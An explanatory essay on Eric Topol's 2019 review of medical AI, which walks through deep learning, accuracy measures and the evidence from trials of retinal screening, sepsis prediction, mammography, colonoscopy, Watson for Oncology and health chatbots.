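# Eric Topol's 2019 review "High-performance medicine: the convergence of human and artificial intelligence"

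## What the review is and the terms it relies on

*High-performance medicine* is a review article on artificial intelligence in medicine whose sole author is the American cardiologist Eric Topol. A review article gathers and judges other researchers' findings rather than reporting a new experiment. This one appeared online in *Nature Medicine* on 7 January 2019 and fills pages 44 to 56 of volume 25. It mostly covers deep learning, the kind of AI in which a many-layered network of simple calculations learns from examples, and how much it had helped doctors, hospitals and patients by the end of 2018.

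Topol founded and directs the Scripps Research Translational Institute in California and earlier led cardiology at the Cleveland Clinic, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Eric J. Topol*, an undated biography. He was among the first researchers to question the heart safety of the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker later withdrew. He has ties to the industry he reviews through advisory posts he declared at several companies, including Verily, a health company owned by Google's parent, and Tempus Labs, which analyses data for cancer care.

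The review is among the most cited works on its subject. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Is Transforming Medical Education*, call it a landmark and count 2,651 citations to it in records gathered up to 16 April 2024. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A bibliometric analysis of the advance of artificial intelligence in medicine*, examined 1,811 papers published from 2019 to 2023 and found that they cited Topol's review more often than any other work, 110 times. *Stakeholder experience with artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2026) lists it among the papers still seeing a surge in citations.

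Topol's review is not the most cited work in the field. *Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine* (2025) lists 5,616 citations for a 2017 survey of deep learning in medical imaging, though the comparison is rough because the counts come from different dates and databases. Topol's review also benefited from its timing. The same study counts 435 papers on medical AI in 2017 and 9,218 in 2022, and a broad review published early in such growth will collect citations partly because thousands of new authors need something to cite in their introductions. Its citation count is good evidence that it received attention, but no evidence that its claims were right.

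### The argument in order

Topol starts by observing that health care takes up more and more money and workers while important outcomes get worse. He points to falling life expectancy in the United States and its high death rates among infants, children and mothers. He thinks other countries share the problem, though the figures he cites are mainly American.

This premise supports the argument less than it seems to. Overdoses, guns and car crashes account for a good part of what shortens American lives, and software that reads scans faster will do nothing about them. The argument is stronger for the narrower faults Topol names next, which a machine might plausibly help with, including missed diagnoses, mistaken treatment, wasted resources and too little time with each patient.

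Topol's second starting point is that scanners, wearable sensors, genome sequencing and electronic records now produce more data than people can analyse unaided, so medicine will have to rely on machines. He then sorts the help machines could give into three levels, according to who would use it.

The first level is clinicians, which takes up the largest part of the review. Most of this work is pattern recognition in X-rays, tissue slides, and images of moles, retinas and the inside of the colon. The review also covers heart tracings and signs of depression. The second level is health systems, meaning hospitals and the organisations that run them. Researchers had trained programs on patients' records to predict deaths, readmissions, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and dementia, and had tried cameras that check whether staff clean their hands. The third level is patients,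 who might use AI to make sense of their own data. The US Food and Drug Administration had already cleared a smartwatch attachment that checks heart rhythm, and several groups were trying to predict how a person's blood sugar would respond to a particular food. Topol concedes that work for patients lagged behind the rest.

After a survey of laboratory uses, such as reading genomes and finding drugs, Topol turns to the limits of AI, including bias, privacy and security, and the lack of transparency. He maintains throughout that medicine has barely begun to combine human and machine intelligence. The reference list is consistent with this. Alongside papers from the leading medical journals, it contains about thirty preprints (papers posted before other scientists have reviewed them), four items from a radiology news site and an article from the *Daily Mail*. A review of heart drugs would not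 normally rely on such sources, but a reviewer of medical AI in 2018 had little choice, because much of the field's work existed in no other form.

At the end of the abstract, Topol says that "marked improvements in accuracy, productivity, and workflow" are likely over time, but he leaves open whether people will use them to repair the relationship between patient and doctor or to wear it down further. If software saves a doctor ten minutes an hour, the doctor could spend that time talking with patients or the employer could book another patient, and the software doesn't determine which happens. Topol also takes up this theme in his book *Deep Medicine*, from the same year.

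### How deep learning works

A patient with diabetes has a photograph taken of one retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels there, and an eye specialist has examined the photograph and labelled it "disease present". A computer stores the photograph as a grid of numbers. At 500 by 500 pixels, with one value per pixel for each of red, green and blue, the grid holds 750,000 numbers.

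The numbers enter the first layer of the network. Each unit in that layer (the usual word is "neuron", though the likeness to a brain cell is slight) takes the values from a small patch of the picture, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on if it is above zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the pixel values, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that shifts the total. With suitable weights, a unit produces a large output at an edge, where dark meets light. The second layer performs the same kind of sum on the first layer's outputs, so its units can respond to combinations of edges, such as a curve or a dot. Units in later layers may respond to a leaking vessel. The last layer combines the outputs of the layer before it into a single number between 0 and 1, the network's score for disease. Suppose the score for this photograph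 is 0.30.

The right answer, according to the specialist's label, was 1. A formula converts the error into a penalty, commonly the negative natural logarithm of the score for the right answer, which here is −ln(0.30), or about 1.20. The training program then works backwards through the layers, calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the penalty, and adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. On a second pass, the same photograph might score 0.34, with a penalty of 1.08.

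Each image changes the weights very little, so developers repeat the procedure with many thousands of labelled images, usually going through the whole collection several times. They stop when the penalty on images held back for checking stops falling. Then they freeze the weights and test the network on photographs that played no part in training.

In older image software, engineers had to specify features such as the appearance of a leaking vessel by hand. The main advance is that the network learns these features from labelled images instead, but this makes it dependent on the labels. If the specialists who supplied them tend to overlook early disease, the trained network will tend to miss it too.

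Box 1 of Topol's review, which explains deep learning, wrongly says that people do not design the network and that the data determine how many layers it has. People choose the architecture (the number of layers, their type and the connections between them) before training, which then sets the weights. Some programs search through candidate architectures automatically, but people decide what those programs may try and how to score the results. Medical researchers of the time often used an existing architecture. A famous 2017 study of skin cancer, for example, used one that Google engineers had designed for sorting everyday photographs. The error matters a little beyond the technical point because it makes the network sound as if it grew by itself out of the data. People make many decisions in designing a network, and those decisions can be examined even when the weights can't be interpreted.

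### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Before a score of 0.34 can serve as a diagnosis, someone has to choose a cut-off above which the system raises an alarm. A lower cut-off catches more people who are ill but also raises more false alarms about healthy people.

Two percentages describe a test's accuracy at a given cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Both can be high even when most positive results are false, if few of the people tested have the disease.

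A hypothetical clinic screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom are ill, using a system with 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity. These values are realistic, close to those of an eye-screening system whose trial Topol discusses. The system flags 87% of the 50 ill people, or about 44, and misses 6 or 7. It correctly clears 91% of the 950 healthy people and gives the other 9%, or about 86, a false alarm. Of the roughly 130 alarms, 44 are therefore right, or about one in three.

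The system has not malfunctioned. Healthy people outnumber ill ones by 19 to 1, so a small error rate among the healthy produces more alarms than a high success rate among the ill. When the disease is commoner, the same system with the same two percentages looks far better:

| Ill people among 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 89 | 9% |
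| 50 | 44 | 86 | 34% |
| 200 | 174 | 72 | 71% |
| 500 | 435 | 45 | 91% |

An alarm multiplies the odds that a person is ill by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which here is 0.87 ÷ 0.09, or about 9.7. Starting odds of 1 to 19 become roughly 1 to 2, while even odds become nearly 10 to 1. The results differ only because the starting odds do. This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one setting to another. In practice they often shift, because patients in a specialist clinic tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to spot.

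Two false alarms for each real case may be acceptable if they only lead to unnecessary visits to an eye doctor, but perhaps not if they lead to biopsies. An all-clear from this system is quite useful. In the first example, the system clears about 871 people, and more than 99% of them are healthy, compared with 95% of the whole group before testing.

Many of the studies in the review lead with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, rather than either percentage. To draw the curve, researchers move the cut-off from one extreme to the other and at each setting plot the share of ill people flagged against the share of healthy people wrongly flagged. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 means perfect ranking.

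The AUC is based on comparisons between one ill person and one healthy person, so it does not depend on how many there are of each. In a toy example, two ill people score 0.9 and 0.6, and three healthy people score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The ill person scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of ill and healthy, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A cut-off of 0.5 gives three alarms, two of them correct. If there are instead ten healthy people at each of those three scores, the ill person scores higher in 50 of 60 pairs, and the AUC is still 0.83. But the same cut-off now gives twelve alarms, two of them correct, so the share of correct alarms falls from two in three to one in six.

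The AUC also covers every possible cut-off, including many that no clinic would use, whereas each patient is assessed at only one. It is still useful for measuring ranking and for comparing two models on the same cases, but a hospital cannot use it to work out how many of its alarms will be false. Topol cautioned that a high AUC need not mean that a tool is useful in the clinic.

### Retrospective, prospective and randomised studies

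How far we can trust any of these figures depends on where they come from. In a retrospective study, researchers test an algorithm on data already collected for other purposes, such as a hospital's archive of X-rays. This is quick and cheap, and it harms nobody. But the researchers may drop blurred or ambiguous images, or put together a test set in which half the cases are diseased. If 91% of an algorithm's alarms are right in such a test set, only 9% might be right when a clinic screens the general public, where the disease is much rarer. And since the patients' care is already over, no doctor acts on the algorithm's results.

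A prospective study removes some of these weaknesses. The researchers write the plan in advance, ideally including the cut-off, and run the system on new patients as they arrive, even when the photographs are poor. The sensitivity and specificity they measure are much closer to what a clinic can expect. But these are measures of accuracy and don't show whether patients benefit. A system can correctly detect disease in patients who never come back for treatment, or disease that their doctor had already found.

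The most reliable way to learn whether AI-supported care helps patients is a randomised trial, a prospective study in which chance decides who gets that care and who gets the usual care. Without random assignment, doctors might use the new tool on their sicker patients, or better-equipped hospitals might be the ones that buy it, and a difference in results could then have nothing to do with the algorithm. With enough patients, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to record. A trial that counts extra polyps found during colonoscopy still doesn't show whether fewer patients die of bowel cancer, which would take far more patients and many more years to establish. Most of the evidence available to Topol was retrospective, so he could report many impressive accuracy figures and still warn of an "AI chasm" between accuracy and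 proof of benefit to patients.

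## Accuracy on medical data and benefit to patients

In most of the studies Topol reviews, researchers give stored images to an algorithm and a panel of doctors and compare their performance. One side clearly does better, but which side often depends on how the researchers set up the comparison.

### Images and slides

A Stanford team trained a 121-layer network on about 112,000 chest X-rays and reported that it detected pneumonia better than four radiologists. Topol was rightly unimpressed. The network's AUC was 0.76, which means that given one patient with pneumonia and one without, it would score the one without higher about a quarter of the time. The comparison also included only four radiologists, and radiologists look for much else besides pneumonia when they read a chest X-ray.

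Another team trained a network on more than 37,000 head CT scans to detect emergencies such as strokes and bleeding. It processed a scan in 1.2 seconds, about 150 times faster than radiologists, but was less accurate. The speed could still help if the software only moves urgent-looking scans to the front of the queue. A radiologist would still read every scan, so an error would cause a delay rather than a missed diagnosis.

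In a contest to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, some algorithms beat a panel of 11 pathologists who had less than a minute for each slide. A pathologist with no time limit did about as well as the best algorithms, so the time limit explains much of the gap between the panel and the algorithms.

In the skin cancer study, a network trained on about 129,000 images matched 21 dermatologists, but the dermatologists saw only photographs. In a clinic they could have felt the mole, asked whether it had changed and looked at the rest of the patient's skin. Every growth in the test had also been biopsied, so a doctor had already found it suspicious, whereas most moles that people show to a doctor are not biopsied.

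The colon study came closer to ordinary practice because doctors used the algorithm during live colonoscopies, on 325 patients. It judged whether tiny polyps were of a type that can become cancerous, and it was right 94% of the time. A reliable answer on the spot would let doctors leave harmless polyps alone. Doctors still had to find the polyps first, and later colonoscopy trials mostly test software that helps find them.

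Only five of the 27 entries in the review's Table 1, which lists comparisons of algorithms with doctors, are labeled "prospective". The colon study is one of the five, but its researchers measured accuracy, not patients' health.

### Diabetic eye disease and the AI chasm

Keane and Topol (2018), in *With an eye to AI and autonomous diagnosis*, used the phrase "AI chasm" for the gap between developing a sound algorithm and using it in the real world. A few months later, Topol's review extended the phrase to the lack of proof that an algorithm benefits patients, even if its AUC is 0.99. The phrase can therefore apply to an algorithm that was never turned into a product, or to one that many clinics use without anyone having checked whether their patients do better.

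Software for detecting diabetic eye disease has advanced further than most medical AI. In 2016 a Google team reported AUCs of 0.99 on two collections of stored retinal photographs. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) then ran a prospective trial of a different system, IDx-DR, which they reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Regular clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training, and the software classified each person as having more than mild disease or not, without a specialist's involvement. For comparison, professional photographers took wider pictures of the same people's eyes, and an expert centre graded them.

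Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had the disease, and the software caught 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, or 91% after the researchers corrected for how they had recruited participants. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop to poorer photographs, a less selected group of patients and a stricter standard, since the experts' pictures covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's. Eye specialists also fell short against the same standard, with sensitivity ranging from 33% to 73% in earlier studies that the paper cites.

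Keane and Topol called the trial a milestone but also described its weaknesses. The estimated sensitivity of 87.2% beat the 85% target, but the margin of error ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could have been below the target. The analysis also left out 40 people whose eyes the expert centre could not grade. If the software was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity falls to 80.7%. Keane and Topol's larger objection was that the trial did not track patients' eyesight, so it could not show whether their vision improved.

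In a small Australian study, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues (2018) ran another system for six months in a practice with four doctors. It flagged 17 of 193 patients, and an ophthalmologist agreed about two. The other 15 were false alarms, some caused by a dirty lens or uneven light.

It is tempting to conclude that the system worked in the laboratory and failed in the clinic. But its specificity in the practice was 92%, almost the same as the 93% it had achieved on stored images. False alarms outnumbered real cases because the disease was rare in the practice, at 1% of patients, compared with about a third of the images in such collections. In the IDx trial the figure was 24%, partly because the researchers had gone looking for people with poorly controlled diabetes. (With only two ill patients,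 the study can say almost nothing about sensitivity.)

The number of false alarms also depends on whose diagnosis the software is compared with. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a Spanish screening programme in which an ophthalmologist re-examined 328 cases where the software had advised a referral but a family doctor had seen only mild disease. The ophthalmologist agreed with the software in 306 of them. The researchers had deliberately picked difficult cases, so the share would not be the same across all disputed alarms, but family doctors' diagnoses were clearly an unreliable standard for judging the software.

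The most encouraging result since then concerns attendance rather than accuracy. Fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* mentions a randomised trial, ACCESS, in which an autonomous AI exam raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. A less accurate exam may save more sight if more people have it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports the maker's claim that more than 1,000 clinics have the IDx-DR system. Neither figure shows how many people kept their sight.

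### Hospital predictions

Table 3 of the review lists programs that use patients' records to predict deaths, readmissions, sepsis, dementia and other outcomes. In a Google study of about 216,000 hospital stays, the AUC was 0.93 for death in hospital but only 0.75 for unplanned readmission. This difference makes sense because blood tests show organ failure, while readmission may depend on whether anyone at home can help the patient take their pills.

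Even with an AUC of 0.93, a model can leave much uncertainty about whether a particular patient will die. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 patients will die in hospital. If the model's scores follow normal distributions, a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of the survivors (980 patients) will catch about 79% of those who die (158 patients). A flagged patient has a 14% chance of dying, seven times the average, which helps in deciding whom a nurse should check first. Yet six out of seven flagged patients will survive, and even an accurate estimate of the group's risk doesn't show which ones.

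The figures in Table 3 also come mostly from past records, and later experience with sepsis shows why that matters. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals used. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but an outside evaluation of about 38,000 hospital stays by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan found 0.63 (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2021). At the alarm setting they tested, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alarms on 18% of all stays. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI-assisted diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that nobody had detected the problem in routine use.

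Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Two years later, another Michigan team found a further fault in the original version. Its AUC was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they already suspect a serious infection, so much of the model's apparent accuracy may have depended on data that reflected the doctors' own suspicions.

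Results for other sepsis software have looked better. Researchers at Johns Hopkins reported in 2022 that patients died less often when staff responded within three hours to alerts from the researchers' system. But the study did not randomize which alerts got a quick response, so better care in general may explain the difference.

The problem extends beyond sepsis. A report from the National Academies Press contrasts the large literature on building risk models with the scant evidence of their successful use. *Crossing the chasm from model performance to clinical impact* (2022), an editorial, discusses a review of 65 randomised trials of AI tools. The prediction tools brought no clinical benefit over usual care in nearly 40% of the trials. Most did show some benefit, but researchers seldom run trials of tools they expect to fail, so the proportion may be lower for AI tools in general.

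### The order of proof

Topol's remedy is for developers to test an algorithm on stored data and publish the results, then test it in real clinics and publish again. Only then should regulators decide on it, and hospitals should wait for that decision before using it. Publishing at both stages gives outsiders a chance to find faults before the product reaches many patients. With Epic's model, they got that chance only after hundreds of hospitals had started using it. Even IDx-DR, one of the best-tested products in the review, departed slightly from this order. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018, and the trial appeared in a journal that August.

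A test in real clinics may measure only accuracy, leaving open whether patients benefit. Keane and Topol knew of an expensive precedent, an older kind of software for marking suspicious spots on mammograms, which the FDA approved in 1998. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms among patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. A large study in 2015 then found that it did not improve accuracy and might lead to missed cancers. Keane and Topol therefore wanted trials that compare care with and without the software being tested, but conceded that random assignment would not be feasible for every product.

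### The mammography trial

Breast screening now has such a trial, called MASAI. Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first estimated the risk and marked suspicious areas, and a second radiologist read only the mammograms the software rated as higher-risk.

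The radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual procedure, and did 44% fewer readings. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, so using AI did not raise the rate of false alarms.

The trial's main aim was to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening is due, and they tend to be aggressive. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88. The difference amounts to about 11 women and could easily be chance, since the margin of error around the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, although Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presents it as a 12% reduction. The trial did meet its aim, but narrowly, because the top of that range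 is just below 1.20.

AI-supported screening found an extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, or about 0.6 even at the hopeful end of the margin of error. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced before the next screening. Some would have kept growing, and finding them earlier may mean easier treatment or a longer life. Others might never have caused symptoms. Doctors call finding these cancers overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment that doesn't help the woman.

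The researchers calculated sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. Finding a harmless cancer therefore raises sensitivity as much as finding a deadly one, so the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% does not establish whether patients benefited.

Among the first 80,000 women, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, and some of these never do. The full results look more favourable. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, puts the increase in invasive tumours at 25%. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, observes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this to suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. The panel may be right, but an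 overdiagnosed invasive cancer would also be small and would not have spread.

Deaths would show whether patients benefit, but as Sánchez points out, none of the trial's three published analyses measured them. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist whom Science Media Centre Spain asked to comment, adds that the trial covered one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists.

Results elsewhere suggest that the gain depends on what the software replaces. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, compares MASAI with two studies without random assignment. When AI replaced one of two radiologists, detection was 4% higher, a difference that may be due to chance. In South Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, adding AI raised detection by about 14%. The reviewers advise against averaging the three results because the studies addressed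 different questions.

AI can also select patients for a better scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on a trial among women whose mammograms were clear but whom AI rated as high-risk. Women who had an additional MRI scan had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure" of those who did not. The software picked out the women who needed the MRI, and the MRI did the detecting.

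A much larger trial has begun recruiting in England, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. With a trial this large, researchers could find out whether interval cancers really fall, though an effect on deaths would take longer to appear.

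### The colonoscopy trials

Software that points out possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy has been through more trials than any other use of medical AI that Topol discusses. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* he counts 40 randomised trials and reports that the software increased detection of polyps and adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) by more than 20%. Later in 2026 he counted 44 trials.

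Sánchez describes two trials in detail. In one, with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 40.4% of patients without the software and 54.8% with it. In the other, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. The first trial's gain was mostly in adenomas smaller than a centimetre, and neither trial measured how many people later developed bowel cancer or died of it.

Most small adenomas never become cancer, and those that do usually take years. Removing more of them should prevent some cancers, but it also leads to more repeat colonoscopies, which cost money and occasionally injure someone. In 2025 a guideline panel writing in the *BMJ* weighed these effects and weakly recommended against routine use.

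### Proven tools that go unused

In his 2026 essay *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, Topol complains that the value of AI for mammograms, CT scans, retinal photographs and colonoscopies is "being missed and essentially disregarded", while doctors and patients have taken up chatbots without waiting for trials. He blames poor reimbursement and the lack of anyone in charge of bringing the tools into use.

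The complaint is strongest for mammography, where a large trial found more cancers with less work. It is much weaker for retinal photographs. Researchers have trained software to estimate a person's risk of heart disease, kidney disease, Parkinson's and Alzheimer's from these images, and Topol thinks everyone who has an eye exam could get such results for more than 15 conditions, for a dollar or nothing. But his evidence is about how well the software predicts. He cites no trial in which people who received a warning from their retinal photograph did better than people who did not. He also cites no trial showing a benefit to patients from a program that found 73% of early pancreatic cancers on scans, compared with 39% for radiologists. The program may well save lives, since doctors usually find this cancer too late. By the standard of his own review, though, these tools have been shown to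 be accurate but not yet to benefit patients.

Regulators are not holding the tools back. Table 2 of the review lists 14 AI products that the FDA had authorised. The agency's own list passed 1,200 in 2025, most of them in radiology. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the growth, because the agency's list goes back to the 1990s and includes older products that Topol left out. Most makers only had to show that their product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and Topol criticises the agency for relying on "low-bar clearance". A hospital choosing among the 1,200 therefore has to find out for itself which ones have been tested in a trial.

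## Warnings about hype, opaque algorithms, bias and privacy

Topol warned in 2019 that hype about medical AI had far exceeded the science. Hype here means claiming more than the evidence supports or using a tool before anyone has shown that it works. His main example, IBM's Watson for Oncology, involved both.

### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. Much of what is known about its faults comes from STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). The medical news site had seen slides that Andrew Norden, a senior IBM doctor, presented to colleagues in 2017. At the time, IBM executives were telling customers that the program used data from real patients. According to the slides, doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had made up the training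 cases, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. One or two doctors per cancer decided which treatment was right, so the program mostly reproduced the preferences of a few specialists.

In one case it recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug carries a prominent warning that it can cause fatal bleeding. Topol cites this error but leaves out the hospital's reply that the advice probably came from a system test and never reached a real patient. Fortune (2018) reported that no patients were harmed, but STAT had written only that the slides didn't mention any harm.

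There is some justification for training on invented patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering argued that old records reflect old standards of care, and a program that learned from them might recommend outdated treatments. IBM's testing is harder to defend. Its published studies measured how often the program agreed with oncologists, a design that made negative findings unlikely, according to the slides. Norden warned that a rigorous study could be "embarrassing at best" with the product already on sale. By 2018, IBM was reporting that 230 hospitals used its cancer and genomics products. In January 2022, it agreed to sell much of Watson Health's data and software to an investment firm, according to AIwire's *IBM Sells Watson Health Assets to Francisco Partners* (2022).

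More broadly, Topol warns that a faulty algorithm can hurt a vast number of patients, while a doctor's mistake hurts one. If 1,000 doctors each treat 100 patients and make a serious error in 2% of cases, independently of one another, they will make about 2,000 errors, and the total will hardly vary. If they all follow one program that has a 2% chance of containing a fault that makes all its advice wrong, the expected number of errors is still 2,000, but the actual number is either zero or 100,000, which is fifty times the expected number.

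A company can correct shared software everywhere at once, whereas 1,000 doctors have to unlearn their mistakes one by one. But this advantage depends on somebody looking for the fault, as the case of Epic's sepsis model showed.

### The virtual medical coach and health chatbots

The review's most ambitious idea for patients is a "virtual medical coach". It would combine a person's medical records, genome and sensor readings with the medical literature to advise them on staying healthy. Most products in 2018 dealt with only a single condition, such as diabetes.

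Something like the coach now exists, though it came from general-purpose language models (AI trained on large amounts of text that answers in ordinary language) rather than medicine. The trade news site Healthcare Dive reports that OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon have released chatbots for health questions, which typically let users connect their medical records.

In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June and found that 34% use chatbots for health, including 25% who use them to work out what is causing their symptoms. Of the users, 47% find the information extremely or very helpful and 48% find it somewhat helpful. But people may also find a confident wrong diagnosis helpful, at least for a while. Doctors also use generative AI. In his essay on the paradox of medical AI, Topol cites an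 American Medical Association survey from March 2026 in which 72% of 1,700 doctors used it for at least one task and 35% used it in direct patient care.

Trials with members of the public have been discouraging. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either one of three language models or any other source they liked. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same models named one less than 35% of the time, and they did no better than the comparison group at either task.

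Much of the models' knowledge didn't help users, because they left out important symptoms and often failed to pick out the right condition when a model mentioned it among other suggestions. A high score on a medical exam is therefore weak evidence of how well a chatbot will help a worried person who doesn't know which details matter.

Topol also describes a test with simulated patients in which the chatbot ChatGPT Health made blatant errors about who needed emergency care, including for patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a small study of 100 real patients, a different model did about as well as primary care doctors at listing possible diagnoses and planning treatment, but the study had no randomised comparison group.

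Topol does not object to using a chatbot as a better search engine or to prepare for an appointment. For diagnosis and treatment, he wants large prospective studies, ideally randomised, in which independent assessors judge patients' health outcomes. Even the better trials do not meet this standard. In one that he cites, ophthalmologists made the diagnosis in 92.2% of cases with AI and 75.4% without it, which shows an improvement in diagnostic accuracy but not in patients' eyesight.

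One objection to these trials is that the models are out of date by the time the results appear. Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI had long since replaced. Topol answers that anyone who thinks a newer model does better should prove it and publish quickly. This seems right, particularly because lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem. But a newer model might still do much better if it asked the questions a doctor would ask.

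The value of a chatbot also depends on what people would do without it. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by an American health policy organisation, 19% of users gave the cost of seeing a professional as a major reason for asking AI. Their realistic alternative may be a web search, so a chatbot doesn't have to match a doctor to be worth using. Other people are giving up care they could have had. Gallup found that 14% of recent users, a projected 14 million American adults, had skipped a visit because of AI advice in the previous 30 days. Nobody has measured how those people fared.

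### Opaque algorithms

A doctor can't learn why a deep network scored one patient 0.9 and another 0.2 by reading its weights, which are all available for inspection but may number in the millions. Topol leaves open whether such opaque algorithms are acceptable in patient care, but he notes that much of medicine is unexplained and that doctors prescribe drugs without knowing how they work.

Psychiatrists, for example, have used lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled explanation of how it works. They accept it because randomised trials showed that it prevents relapses. If the analogy holds, an opaque algorithm with good trials behind it should be acceptable too. But most of the algorithms in the review had no such trials, so the analogy doesn't justify accepting them.

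Explanations are still worth asking for, because they can expose a fault before any patient is at risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. A neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for a simpler method. But a third model, made of readable rules, contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

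In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Sending them home on a model's advice would have taken away the care that kept them alive. The neural network had trained on the same records and had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could check, so the researchers decided against using it. More testing on stored data would not have revealed the danger, because the prediction was correct for patients treated in the usual way. A randomised trial might have revealed it, but only after some patients had died.

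Explanations of deep networks are often poor. A common method produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the network's score. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced networks' trained weights with random numbers and found that some kinds of map hardly changed. Such maps can't explain what a network has learned, because they look much the same when it has learned nothing. A law that demanded explanations might therefore give doctors false confidence. It would be more sensible to use explanations to find faults and to rely on trials to establish benefit.

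Topol also writes that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires transparency before an algorithm can be used for patient care. This overstates the law. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. Lawyers argued for years over whether this included an explanation of the particular decision. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a credit check, that it does. But a right to ask about a decision doesn't require software to pass a test before a hospital can use it, and the right may not apply when the software only advises a doctor. The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to what Topol described. It requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the results.

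Patients seem to want something simpler than an explanation of the algorithm. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of American adults think it extremely or very important that providers disclose when they use AI. A hospital can do that even if nobody understands how the algorithm works.

### Bias

Topol warns that AI could widen health gaps between groups, because richer patients may get it first and its training data may leave some people out.

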